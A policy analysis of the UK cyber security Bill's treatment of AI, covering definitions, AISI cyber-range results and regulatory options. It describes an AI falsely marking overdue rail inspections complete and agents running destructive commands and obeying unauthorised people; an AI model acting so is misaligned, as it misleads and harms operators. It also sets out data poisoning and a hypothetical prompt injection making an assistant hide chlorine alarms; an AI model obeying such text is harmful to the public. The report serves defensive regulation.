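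His case is stronger because judges sometimes take the express mention of one thing to exclude others. If Parliament wrote AI into the reporting duty but not the security duty, an operator could argue that the security duty does not cover AI. Drafters can prevent this by stating that the mention of AI does not limit any other duty, but they can easily forget to do so.

Naming AI could also delay defenders' access to new models. Smith, who opposes the government's October clause, argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs quick access to American and Chinese models, partly to find security flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This happened before the Bill had any AI clause, so the research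 doesn't measure the effect of adding one. But it suggests that developers respond to regulation by holding models back, and a clause that names their product is more likely to have that effect than a general duty on hospitals.

### The case for naming AI

At the Commons second reading, Murray listed the rise of AI among the changes since 2018 and said that cyber-criminals were using it "to their advantage", but the Bill he went on to describe had no provision on AI. When the SNP MP Pete Wishart asked for measures against AI systems that copy news content without permission, perhaps including a register of bots, Murray replied that copyright was outside a Bill "kept very tight" to deal with cyber security. That is a fair reason to leave out copyright, but it doesn't explain why the Bill leaves out AI-enabled attacks, which are a cyber-security issue.

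In the same debate, Sir Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former minister, argued that the Bill should place requirements on the public sector. In his experience, ministers talk about cyber security until other priorities overtake it, and a legal requirement forces them to think about it. This is also one of the better arguments for specific wording on AI, which ministers could neglect in the same way if the only relevant provision is a power they may choose not to use.

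In the Lords on 14 July, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that AI was increasing the scale and sophistication of attacks but "does not appear to feature in the legislation", according to Westminster Brief. He added that the Bill had to remain relevant because Parliament was unlikely to legislate on the subject every year. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that parliamentarians in the debate said the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it".

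Effingham's speech partly undermines the complaint. He also objected that the Bill mentioned neither quantum codebreaking nor "weaponised disinformation", and a Bill that named every such threat would become the sort of list Narayan wanted to avoid. Leaving out the word "AI" also doesn't in itself create a gap, because the general duty already applies to attacks that use AI.

Lloyd's answer provides a more convincing example of a gap. It described the duty as managing risks "from hackers", yet an AI agent could delete a hospital's waiting list by mistake without any hacker being involved. The existing definitions can cover that incident, but an operator who relied on the minister's description would not think to prepare for it.

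The other good argument for naming AI is that doing so could help collect data on its role in incidents. The Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer introduced the February amendments in committee for the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed. They would have required incident reports to give details of any AI involved. Spencer saw them as a way to build a dataset, and he asked Narayan how large the problem was. Narayan acknowledged the risk but gave no figure, and the committee let Spencer withdraw the amendment without a vote.

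Murray told the Commons that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. His figures did not separate out attacks that used AI. Technology-neutral reporting rules tend to produce totals like these, which give ministers little basis for judging whether AI deserves priority.

### Evidence on AI-enabled attacks

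The NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reports a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally meant for security testing that direct AI agents to probe and break into networks. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

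These frameworks are quicker and more thorough than a human attacker without them, learn immediately from failed attempts, and cost little to run against many targets. Attackers can now find an exposed password or unprotected interface within minutes, when it might previously have gone unnoticed for years. However, the NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. It concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

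The NCSC's other publications that autumn mostly agree. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, who runs the agency, gave the same explanation on 3 November for a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. AI is also helping software makers find and fix flaws, and Horne noted that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month. These fixes protect an operator only once it has installed them.

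Ministers often argue for ordinary good practice by pointing out that organisations with Cyber Essentials, the government's certificate for basic security controls, are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because organisations that choose to get a certificate are probably more careful in other ways too.

A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to reconcile with the view that good practice is enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network for testing attackers. A model first completed one of AISI's ranges in April, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took it over in every completed run, while an older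 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, endpoint protection, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The models were told to recover the password hash of the research domain's administrator, but not how to do it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

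A real operator might have defended itself better than Zero Energy did. No people or AI systems were watching the network and responding to alerts, the security updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured what they could do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. But AISI thought that a larger budget or a human directing the model could have improved the model's results.

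Where AI is the attacker's tool, this evidence favours the government. The shortcomings of Zero Energy are ordinary, and a regulator can already require an energy firm to watch its alerts and install updates as part of "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Adding "including attacks that use AI" to the duty would not require the firm to do anything different. The evidence does show that the standard has to rise quickly. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns all organisations that progress in frontier models changes their risk calculations. Regulators can respond through guidance and codes of practice without a definition of AI.

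The findings on attacks give much less support to neutral drafting where an organisation's own AI causes the incident, which is a different problem. Joint guidance on agents from the NCSC and its partners abroad warns that agents can act too fast for people to review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. ICAEW's *cyber roundup new ai agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body, summarises an AISI incident report in which human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage. Good practice therefore helps here too, but an operator also needs some practices specifically for agents, such as reviewing what they do and restricting their access to the open internet. A rule meant to give early warning that someone has lost control of an agent also has to identify agents somehow.

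The evidence therefore supports naming AI in provisions that require information about AI systems or deal with an agent that is out of control, but not in the general security duty. Narayan had moved some way in this direction by October, when he told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

### Three ways to define AI

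MPs and ministers proposed three different terms. Mohamed's February amendments referred to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". New clause 12, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled for the Commons report stage, would have let ministers take powers to shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. It included a long definition of "AI system". The government's October clause refers to an "AI agent" and leaves the definition to regulations.

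| Element | February amendments | New clause 12 | Government's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | "Based on machine learning" | "Machine-based" and able to "infer" | For regulations to settle |
| Independence from people | "Autonomous", unless it is "adaptive" | Not needed | "Agent" suggests some |
| Change during use | "Adaptive", unless it is "autonomous" | Not needed | Not needed in ordinary usage |
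| What it produces | Anything | An output such as a prediction or decision, or an influence on its environment | "Agent" suggests actions |

The amendments do not define any of the words in the February wording. The "or" means that a system needs to be only autonomous or adaptive, not both. "Autonomous" could describe anything that acts without a person's approval, including much ordinary office software. "Adaptive" could mean that a system continues to learn while in use, or that it learned from data at some point, in which case every machine-learning system is adaptive.

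"Based on machine learning" is a more useful limit because it excludes software that follows rules written by hand. It is less clear how this limit applies to mixed products. A typical AI agent is a language model inside a large amount of conventional code. If a bug in that code makes the agent fail, its owner could argue that the part that failed was not based on machine learning.

In new clause 12, *Alex Sobel's amendment* (Sobel, 2026) defines an AI system as a "machine-based" system that can infer from its input how to generate "predictions, digital content, recommendations, decisions or other similar outputs", or how to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system must do so in pursuit of an "explicit or implicit objective". Much of this resembles the definition in the EU's AI Act, but it leaves out that Act's reference to autonomy.

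The clause distinguishes AI from other software almost entirely by the word "infer", but does not explain what counts as inferring. Every computer program is machine-based and takes inputs, and probably every useful one has at least an implicit objective. A statistician would say that a spreadsheet infers when it fits a line to last year's water demand and extends it to next year. A judge might disagree, but a water company would need to know whether the law treats its spreadsheet as AI before a case reached court.

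"AI agent" appears to be the narrowest of the three terms, because in ordinary usage an agent takes actions, while an AI system may only produce an answer for someone to read. But the term will have no fixed legal meaning until ministers define it in regulations. Leaving the definition to regulations lets ministers consult the industry and change the definition as products change. It also means Parliament has had to consider the clause without knowing which systems it covers, which is part of Smith's complaint that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion with little scrutiny.

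The definitions also differ in whose AI they cover. The February wording sets no limit, so it could include an attacker's model as well as the victim's. A water company can describe its own AI systems but often won't know what its attacker used. Current attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. A drafter who wants reliable information should limit the question to systems that the reporting organisation or its suppliers operate, or ask about an attacker's AI only as far as the organisation knows.

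### The definitions tested on four systems

Suppose a water company uses four systems. Its spam filter learns from the messages that staff mark as junk. Another system predicts which pumps are likely to fail, using a model that the company's engineers trained in 2024 and have not changed since. An anomaly detector monitors the company's network and updates its model of normal traffic every night. An AI agent built on a language model maintains the company's servers and has administrator access.

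| System | February amendments | New clause 12 | "AI agent" in its ordinary sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed pump model | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Learning anomaly detector | Yes | Yes | No, if it only raises alerts |
| Agent with administrator access | Yes, unless human approval means it is not "autonomous" | Yes | Yes |

The **spam filter** easily meets the February wording because it uses machine learning, adapts, and moves messages without asking anyone. New clause 12 also covers it, because the filter infers from each message whether to deliver it. Neither result is useful, since hardly anyone thinks the law needs special provisions for spam filters. If the company replaced the filter with a list of banned words, the February wording would no longer apply, and new clause 12 probably wouldn't either, though the staff might not notice any difference.

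The February wording is too narrow to cover the **pump model**. The model no longer learns, and it only gives a probability to an engineer, who decides what to do, so it falls outside the definition on the more natural reading of "adaptive". Yet someone who tampered with it could hide the signs of a failing pump until a town lost its water. If the company let the same model shut down pumps by itself, the system would become autonomous and the definition would apply. That distinction might be sensible if the aim is to regulate automatic action, but it's a poor one if the aim is to learn about attacks on AI. New clause 12 avoids the problem by mentioning predictions.

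The **anomaly detector** fits the February wording best. Because it continues to learn, an intruder could increase the traffic a little each night until the detector treated the theft of customer records as normal. That is an unusual way for security software to fail, and other operators would benefit from hearing about it. A provision limited to AI agents would not cover the detector. It might if the detector could also disconnect suspicious computers, because it would then be taking actions, although it would have very few to choose from.

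All three terms should cover the **agent with administrator access**, but a company could dispute this under the February wording. The underlying language model usually stays fixed while the agent is in use, so the agent may not be adaptive in the stricter sense, and would then have to qualify as autonomous. If the company requires an employee to approve each command, and the employee approves 300 a day with barely a glance, the company could argue that a person is in charge and the agent is not autonomous. A drafter should expressly rule out that argument, because such approval does little to reduce the risk.

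New clause 12 clearly covers the agent, but it does not distinguish it from the spam filter. This is unlikely to matter much for the shutdown power, which ministers could use only if an AI system had contributed to a security or operational compromise that posed a "catastrophic risk". However, the clause also requires standing rules for data centres "used for the training, deployment or operation of AI systems", with no mention of catastrophe. Nearly every data centre runs a spam filter or something like it, so those rules could apply to nearly all of them.

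The clause is also too narrow in one respect. It covers an emergency only if it is at least partly caused by an AI system that a data centre has made available to essential services or to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK. An agent that an AI developer is still testing internally may meet neither condition. If it escaped from the test environment and disrupted the water company, ministers might have no power under the clause to shut down the agent or the data centre.

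A drafter can define AI differently for different provisions, because no one definition suits every purpose. A duty to provide information can use a broad term such as "AI system", since including too much only adds some form-filling, and the duty can limit this by applying only to serious incidents. A duty or power that deals with loss of control needs a narrower term. It could define an AI agent as software that uses a machine-learning model to choose and carry out a series of actions in a network and information system, whether or not a person approves them. This definition would cover the water company's server agent but not the spam filter or the pump model. It would also exclude an anomaly detector whose only action was to disconnect computers, even though such a detector could do serious harm by disconnecting the wrong ones.

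Ministers could put a definition like this in the Bill and take a power to amend it by regulations. In the Lords, the minister said that most of the Bill's delegated powers would require consultation and the affirmative procedure, under which both Houses must approve the regulations. Using the same procedure here would let ministers update the definition as the technology changes, and MPs and peers could examine the original wording before agreeing to the power.

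## Protecting AI systems from attack under a general security duty

The general security duty requires operators of essential services to protect the AI systems their services rely on, but does not specify how. Some attacks on AI systems succeed even when the code has no flaw and nobody has stolen a password.

### How attacks on AI systems differ

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote, but an AI model learns its behaviour from data, and a language model also takes instructions in ordinary language. An attacker can therefore change what a model does without altering its code.

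An attacker can corrupt an AI system by putting false examples into its training data, which is called data poisoning. For example, an intruder can gradually teach an anomaly detector to accept theft as normal, and scanning the software for flaws won't reveal the change. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), voluntary guidance from the former technology department, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Developers who train on public data should therefore record where each item came from and when they copied it, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against their records.

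In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that a hijacked agent acts with its own legitimate permissions. The logs may then show only an authorised account doing things it is allowed to do. A program can check that a date field contains a date, but no check is as reliable for a paragraph of English, where the same sentence could be a harmless quotation or a command. Filters therefore stop only some of these attacks.

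Attackers can also steal the model. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and practise attacks on it in private. Even without the weights, an attacker can learn about the training data by sending many queries and analysing the answers. This is a risk for an operator whose model was trained on maps of its network or on patient records. Under the DSIT code, developers should limit how fast outsiders can query a model.

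A compromised supplier can pass on a model that someone has tampered with, and such problems are hard to trace. When researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component, in 2021, many organisations could not tell whether they were affected because they did not know what their software contained, according to *Written evidence submitted by Richard Holland*. Customers know even less about what is inside an AI model. Developers can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which proves that a file is the one they released but not that the training data was clean. DCMS's *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) introduces the vendor risk management framework that the government proposed in the Lords committee. The framework would probably do more about suppliers that ministers distrust than about a reputable supplier with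 a poisoned model.

Excessive permissions make all of these attacks worse. Mishcon de Reya describes a study in which AI agents had access to email, a command line and persistent memory. The agents carried out destructive commands, followed instructions from people who had no authority over them and let outsiders take partial control of the system. As in ordinary IT, the remedy is to give each account only the access it needs. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) summarises international guidance that also recommends temporary credentials and starting agents on separate, low-risk tasks.

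The advice differs on how far to rely on people. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* puts human vigilance ahead of technical barriers where agents are more capable, while Mishcon de Reya recommends building limits outside the agent, because a provider cannot count on an agent to follow instructions. An operator needs both, but the external limits should come first because they still work when the person on duty is tired or inattentive.

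### What the general duty already requires

All five kinds of attack fit the definition of security in the NIS Regulations. Poisoning damages integrity, and theft of a model breaches confidentiality. Prompt injection can do either, or can stop the service. The Regulations don't mention agents, but that would not be a defence for an operator that gave an agent unrestricted access to its network.

The operator also could not easily claim that the risks were unknown. It must have regard to the state of the art, and Osborne Clarke reports that the Information Commissioner's Office has warned organisations about corrupted training data and prompt injection. The Regulations also require operators of essential services to have regard to relevant guidance from their own regulator.

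The duty is harder to apply where no reliable defence exists. Nobody knows how to block every hidden instruction, so the duty cannot sensibly require a hospital to do that, but it can require the hospital to assume that some will get through and to limit what the model can then do. A hidden instruction that gets through therefore does not in itself prove a breach of the duty. The regulator would have to ask whether the model needed the access it had, and whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

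The duty also can't give an operator information that only its supplier has. A water company can ask an AI developer how it checked its training data and refuse to buy if the answer is poor, but a small customer has little power to insist on an audit. EU product rules partly address this by placing security duties on the maker.

In her written answer of 17 February, Baroness Lloyd advised organisations to use Cyber Essentials and the government's Cyber Governance Code. Parallel Parliament records her saying that defences against AI-driven threats are "essentially the same" as those against traditional ones. That is mostly right when the attacker uses AI, but it is less helpful when the AI is the target, because Cyber Essentials covers matters such as updates, access and malware, and does not test whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. Her own department had justified its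 AI code by saying that AI has "distinct differences to software".

### How a regulator would judge the measures

A regulator can use NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* to turn the general duty into more specific questions. The framework's four objectives divide into 14 principles, which divide into 41 outcomes. For each outcome, an assessor compares the organisation with a list of indicators and marks it "achieved", "not achieved" or, in some cases, "partially achieved". To be marked "achieved" or "partially achieved", the organisation normally needs to meet every indicator listed for that level, while a single indicator listed under "not achieved" is normally enough for that mark. Assessors can accept other measures that serve the same purpose, because NCSC designed the indicators to inform expert judgement, not as a checklist.

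| Attack | Main parts of the framework | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Assurance (A2.c); software development (A4.b) | Has the operator tested the model, or only accepted the vendor's claims? |
| Prompt injection | Secure by design (B4.a) | Does it check incoming content and restrict what the model can do? |
| Theft of a model | Data security (B3) | Who can copy the model, and what company data did it learn from? |
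| Compromised supplier | Supply chain (A4.a) | Do contracts include security duties, and does anyone monitor the supplier's access? |
| Excessive permissions | Identity and access control (B2) | Does each automated account have only the access it needs? |

NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025) makes some of this more explicit by adding the introduction of "new or emergent technologies" to the events that should prompt a risk assessment, according to its record of changes. This indicator applies even at the "partially achieved" level, so a hospital that added a language model to patient triage without reassessing its risks would struggle to reach that level.

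Two other indicators concern "automated decision-making technologies". One calls for restrictions that prevent these systems from taking actions that could harm the network and information systems behind the service, which suits AI agents well. The other requires the operator to understand how the technology works and be able to replicate its decisions. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may update it at short notice. The operator can pay for a fixed version and record every input and output, but the model's operation would still be hard to describe as "well understood". Read literally, this indicator might prevent almost any operator that lets a language model make decisions from being rated "achieved". An assessor would have to decide whether full records and human approval were an adequate substitute.

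Both indicators appear only in the "achieved" column. The regulator, not NCSC, decides what level an organisation must reach, usually through a profile that requires some outcomes in full and others in part. If a sector's profile requires only "partially achieved" on secure design and secure configuration, operators can meet it without satisfying either indicator. A regulator worried about AI could raise those two targets without new law.

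### The voluntary Code and the ETSI standard

The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice fills in much of the detail that the framework leaves out. DSIT published it on 31 January 2025, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents supported the plan. It is voluntary, and it is mainly for three groups:

- **Developers** create or adapt AI models or systems.
- **System operators** put AI into their own infrastructure, or do so for customers under contract.
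- **Data custodians** control the data that a model uses, and who may use it.

An organisation can belong to more than one group. A hospital that installs a model is a system operator, and if it then trains the model further on its own records, it is also a developer. Companies that only resell models are probably outside the Code, as are academics whose systems will never go into use.

The Code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. At the design stage, organisations shall assess AI-specific threats and give a system only the permissions it needs. During development, they shall keep an inventory of their models and data, secure their supply chain and test the system before release. Once the system is in use, developers shall provide security updates where possible and operators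 shall log what the system and its users do. When they retire the system, they shall securely delete its data.

The difference between "shall" and "should" matters most for monitoring. Under the Code, system operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them for anomalies, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without ever looking at the logs. The Code is stricter about recovery. Operators "shall" create, test and maintain a recovery plan, though they only "should" make sure they can restore a known good state.

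ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the Code. It then turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries were consulted on the standard. The standard keeps the Code's 13 principles. A separate guide works through cases such as a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments. ETSI has also mapped the standard's requirements to the EU's AI Act and to American and Singaporean guidance, so a developer that sells in several countries can reuse much of its work.

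The NIS Regulations do not require operators to follow the Code or the standard, but operators can make either binding on a supplier by contract. The standard is probably the better choice because it has a version number and suppliers abroad are more likely to know it. DSIT, the department that published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, promised in it to update the Code to match the standard, but DSIT no longer exists.

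### Four ways to set more specific duties

Ministers and Parliament could go further than voluntary guidance in several ways. The clause numbers below come from the Bill's first print, and the times are rough estimates.

| Route | Speed of change | Legal force | Scrutiny by Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Weeks or months | Indirect: it helps to show what is "appropriate" | None required |
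| Statutory code (clause 36) | Several months | Recommended steps; following them counts as evidence | Consultation and a parliamentary procedure under clause 37 |
| Regulations (clause 29) | Perhaps a year | Binding | Consultation, then both Houses approve or reject the text |
| Duty in the Act | Years, if it takes another Act | Binding | MPs and peers can amend the text line by line |

**Guidance** is the easiest to correct when a new attack appears, and most current advice on agents takes this form. But an organisation under financial pressure can read it, decide that following it costs too much, and hope the regulator agrees.

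**A statutory code** has more weight, but an operator can depart from it if it can show that its own approach meets the duty equally well. Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the code would describe recommended steps for complying with the law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 36* (2026). He agreed with the Conservative spokesman that these would not be the only acceptable steps, and he offered to write to the committee about the exact legal interpretation, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026) shows. The freedom to depart from the code is useful for AI, where the best defence may change before ministers can revise the text.

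PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, wanted Parliament to press ministers for a code on AI. It argued in written evidence that the voluntary Code offers no route to enforceable standards, and that general security guidance misses problems such as gradual changes in a model's learned behaviour. Clause 38 makes compliance with a statutory code admissible as evidence, which PauseAI UK calls an "evidential presumption". That term overstates the clause's effect, because a tribunal can consider the evidence without having to accept that the operator complied. A regulator could also cite the voluntary Code as evidence of good practice.

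PauseAI UK's amendment would have required less than the group argued for. The Secretary of State would have had to consider, within 12 months, whether to issue a code for systems that use machine learning, and to publish reasons for any decision not to. A minister could therefore have complied by publishing reasons instead of a code. The amendment would still have been useful, because clause 36 only provides that ministers "may" issue a code, and a published refusal would have given MPs something to challenge.

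Regulations under clause 29 can impose obligations. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026) records that Narayan called the clause the "key pillar" of the Bill's powers to keep the law up to date. The clause covers measures to identify and reduce the risk of "security or operational compromises" and to limit the harm they do, according to UK Parliament's copy of the memorandum on delegated powers. The word "operational" suggests that ministers could deal with failures as well as attacks. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 41* reports that any change to regulated organisations' duties would need consultation and a vote in both Houses. The October clause on AI agents could also lead to security requirements specific to agents.

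PauseAI UK proposed that regulations under the Bill require providers of essential services to be able to disconnect a machine-learning system and continue at a reduced level without it, and to test both abilities periodically and report the results. The reasoning is persuasive, because an operator has a strong reason to leave a compromised system running if switching it off would also cut off a town's water. But PauseAI UK's main example is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers and did not involve AI. That example supports a fallback requirement for any system that an essential service depends on, and a drafter could write such a requirement without defining AI.

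**A duty in the Act** gives operators the most certainty and would stay in force even if a minister lost interest. Its wording would also stay fixed the longest, so it suits a general aim, such as keeping the service running without a system that has been compromised, better than a list of technical controls.

Richard Holland, who advises public bodies on cyber security, asked MPs to avoid "AI-specific compliance frameworks" and instead make organisations practise for incidents. In his experience, organisations pass audits and then find during an attack that nobody reads the logs, senior managers have never rehearsed their decisions, and systems take far longer to restore than planned. He wants them to rehearse attacks that use AI, watch their own models for abnormal behaviour, and show that they can suspend a model, retrain it or return to an earlier version.

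Holland names few of the organisations behind these findings and gives no figures for how common the failures are, so his evidence is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it. Some of his proposals, such as retraining models, are specific to AI, so he and PauseAI UK disagree less than they seem to. Both want operators to test whether they can cope when a model fails, and either the code or regulations could require this.

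PauseAI UK and Holland differ more on whether every sector should have the same rules. PauseAI UK favours one code for all sectors because models fail in similar ways wherever they are used. Holland warns that uniform expectations can obscure the differences between sectors and the risks that matter most during an incident. The Cyber Assessment Framework is a sensible compromise because its outcomes are common to all sectors, but each regulator sets the target for its own. A statutory code on AI could work the same way.

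### A language-model assistant in a water company's control room

Suppose a water company that serves 900,000 people adds a language-model assistant to its control room. The assistant reads alarms, maintenance reports and emails from suppliers, and recommends what the staff should do. It runs on an AI developer's servers. At first it can only give advice, but the company hopes to let it adjust pumps and chlorine dosing later.

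Suppose an attacker breaks into a pump supplier's email account and sends a water company a routine-looking notice. It contains hidden instructions for the company's AI assistant to treat low-chlorine alarms at one treatment works as sensor faults until Friday. The attack wastes half an hour if staff can still see the original alarm and have to test the water before dismissing it. But if the assistant decides which alarms staff see, the company could supply poorly disinfected water for days.

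Under the existing duty, the company should assess the risk before it installs the assistant, keep the alarm panel independent of it and give it no access to the pumps. Under the Cyber Assessment Framework, a company does not even partially achieve resilient design if staff can reach email or browse the web from the systems that support the essential service. An assistant that reads email therefore belongs outside the control network. The company could send it copies of the readings over a one-way link, so that a hijacked assistant could mislead the staff but not operate the equipment.

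If the company later lets the assistant change chlorine doses, a separate controller with fixed limits should reject any unsafe dose it requests, because advice to "be careful with instructions in emails" will not be enough. The one-way link will no longer work, so the company will need to replace it with a narrow, closely monitored connection.

What else the company must do depends on the route that ministers or Parliament choose:

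| Route | Assumed content | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The current international advice on agents | Consider temporary credentials and a low-risk trial, and be ready to explain its choices |
| Statutory code | The "shall" provisions of the voluntary Code | Limit permissions, check the developer's security, test the assistant before use, log its actions and test a recovery plan, or show that another approach works as well |
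| Clause 29 regulations | PauseAI UK's proposal | Be able to disconnect the assistant and run essential functions without it, test both and send the regulator the results |
| Duty in the Act | For example, a person must approve every change to dosing | Keep that approval step until Parliament changes the law, even if a safer method appears |

For this company, the detailed measures would best go in a code, because prompt injection defences change quickly and the company may find better ones than the code recommends. The fallback requirement belongs in regulations, because it is expensive to meet and a company might otherwise put it off, and because it will still be relevant after the current model is outdated.

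For the test, the company could disconnect the assistant without warning for a full shift once a year, with senior managers taking part, and record how long staff take to find and deal with a simulated chlorine fault. The shift should include new staff who have only ever worked with the assistant.

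## Reporting incidents that involve AI

The Bill requires some organisations to report what happened when security measures fail. Clause 15 sets out what they must report and how quickly, and clause 16 covers telling customers. The clause numbers and wording here come from UK Parliament's first print of the Bill. Business Quarter still described the same deadlines in late November 2026, but the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December.

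### The reporting procedure

Under the Bill, an event counts as an incident if it has an adverse effect on how network and information systems run or on their security, or if it is "capable of having" one (Narayan, Commons committee, 10 February, via TheyWorkForYou). The 2018 definition covers only events that actually have an adverse effect.

Most incidents are still not reportable. An operator of essential services has to report one only if it "has affected or is affecting" the operation or security of the systems behind the service, and its impact in the UK has been, is or is likely to be significant. The operator judges significance by:

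- how far the incident disrupts the service;
- how many users it affects;
- how long it lasts;
- how large an area it affects;
- whether it compromises the confidentiality, authenticity, integrity or availability of users' data.

Digital and managed service providers must also consider the effect on their users' systems, and on the economy or daily life. Narayan said the government would consult on a threshold for each sector and set it in regulations. The government plans to have the thresholds in place before the new reporting duties take effect.

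He gave two examples of incidents that the current rules miss. In one, criminals copy confidential data without interrupting the service. In the other, a hostile actor gets into a water company's network and waits, ready to cut off supplies. The new test should cover both, because it includes likely impact and harm to data.

An organisation that becomes aware of a reportable incident has 24 hours to send a first notice, which need only contain its name, the service affected and brief details. It must send a full report within 72 hours of becoming aware. In that report it must describe, as far as it knows, when the incident happened, how long it lasted, its type and its impact. If an incident at another regulated organisation caused it, the report must include that too. The organisation sends both documents to the regulator and copies them to the NCSC at the same time.

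The reporting period starts when the organisation knows that a *reportable* incident has occurred, so the start time can be disputed. For example, a company could know on Monday that its AI system had behaved oddly but not realise until Wednesday that the effects were significant. When an MP asked whether organisations would face consequences for reporting late, Narayan said regulators would set out their expectations in guidance, and that timeliness would be one part of a wider assessment.

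| Who reports | What makes an incident reportable | Regulator | Must they tell customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of essential services | An actual effect on its systems, and an actual or likely significant impact | The sector's regulator | No |
| Data centre operator | A significant impact that has happened, is likely or "could have" happened | Ofcom | Yes |
| Digital or managed service provider | The same test as for operators, with two extra factors | Information Commission | Yes |
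| Critical supplier | Nothing, until ministers make regulations | Depends on who designates it | No |

The last row matters for AI developers because a regulator is most likely to bring them into the regime as critical suppliers. PauseAI UK pointed out in its evidence that the Bill lets ministers impose duties on designated suppliers but doesn't require it. The group wanted every designated supplier to have reporting duties equivalent to an operator's.

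Clause 16 requires the provider to notify affected customers, but only after it submits the full report. It must then take reasonable steps to identify the UK customers the incident has probably harmed, and notify them as soon as reasonably practicable. A hospital could therefore wait more than three days to hear that its IT provider's AI agent had exposed its records. The provider can tell the hospital sooner, and a sensible hospital would put a much shorter deadline in the contract. According to the notes by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the notice must describe the incident and explain why the provider thinks it affects that customer.

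### New failures with small effects

PauseAI UK mainly objects that clause 15 grades incidents by their effects. Suppose a rail company uses an AI system to manage track inspections, and the system starts marking overdue inspections as complete because that shortens its queue. A supervisor notices after it has done this six times. No train is late and no data leaks, so the company doesn't have to report the incident. Another company using the same model never hears about the problem, and six months later it misses a hundred inspections.

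The group argues that this matters more for AI than for other software, because engineers cannot trace a model's failure through its code as they can an ordinary bug. A single operator may be unable to tell whether a failure is a one-off or a sign of a general weakness, so someone has to compare cases across operators. The AI Security Institute is the obvious body to do this, but PauseAI UK says the institute would have to rely on voluntary disclosure and public reports, because the Bill creates no route for incident reports to reach it.

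The group overstates parts of its argument. It calls the criteria "purely quantitative", but one criterion is whether the incident compromises data. A full report also has to describe the nature of the incident, so a regulator should learn something about the cause of any failure serious enough to report. Failures too small to report are a problem with ordinary software too.

There is a reporting gap for failures below the threshold. Clause 15 also doesn't mention the Institute or require anyone to inform it. Regulators and the NCSC may use a report to warn other regulated organisations, and may tell the public if there is a good reason to. The NCSC may also alert authorities abroad. But the Institute might not learn of even a serious AI failure unless someone chose to tell it.

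### The February amendments

Eight amendments that MPs debated on 5 February would have addressed this. TheyWorkForYou gives their full text.

| Amendments | Change | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 7 | A new factor in judging significance: whether the incident involves "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" that materially involve the AI systems described below | Operators of essential services, digital service providers, managed service providers |
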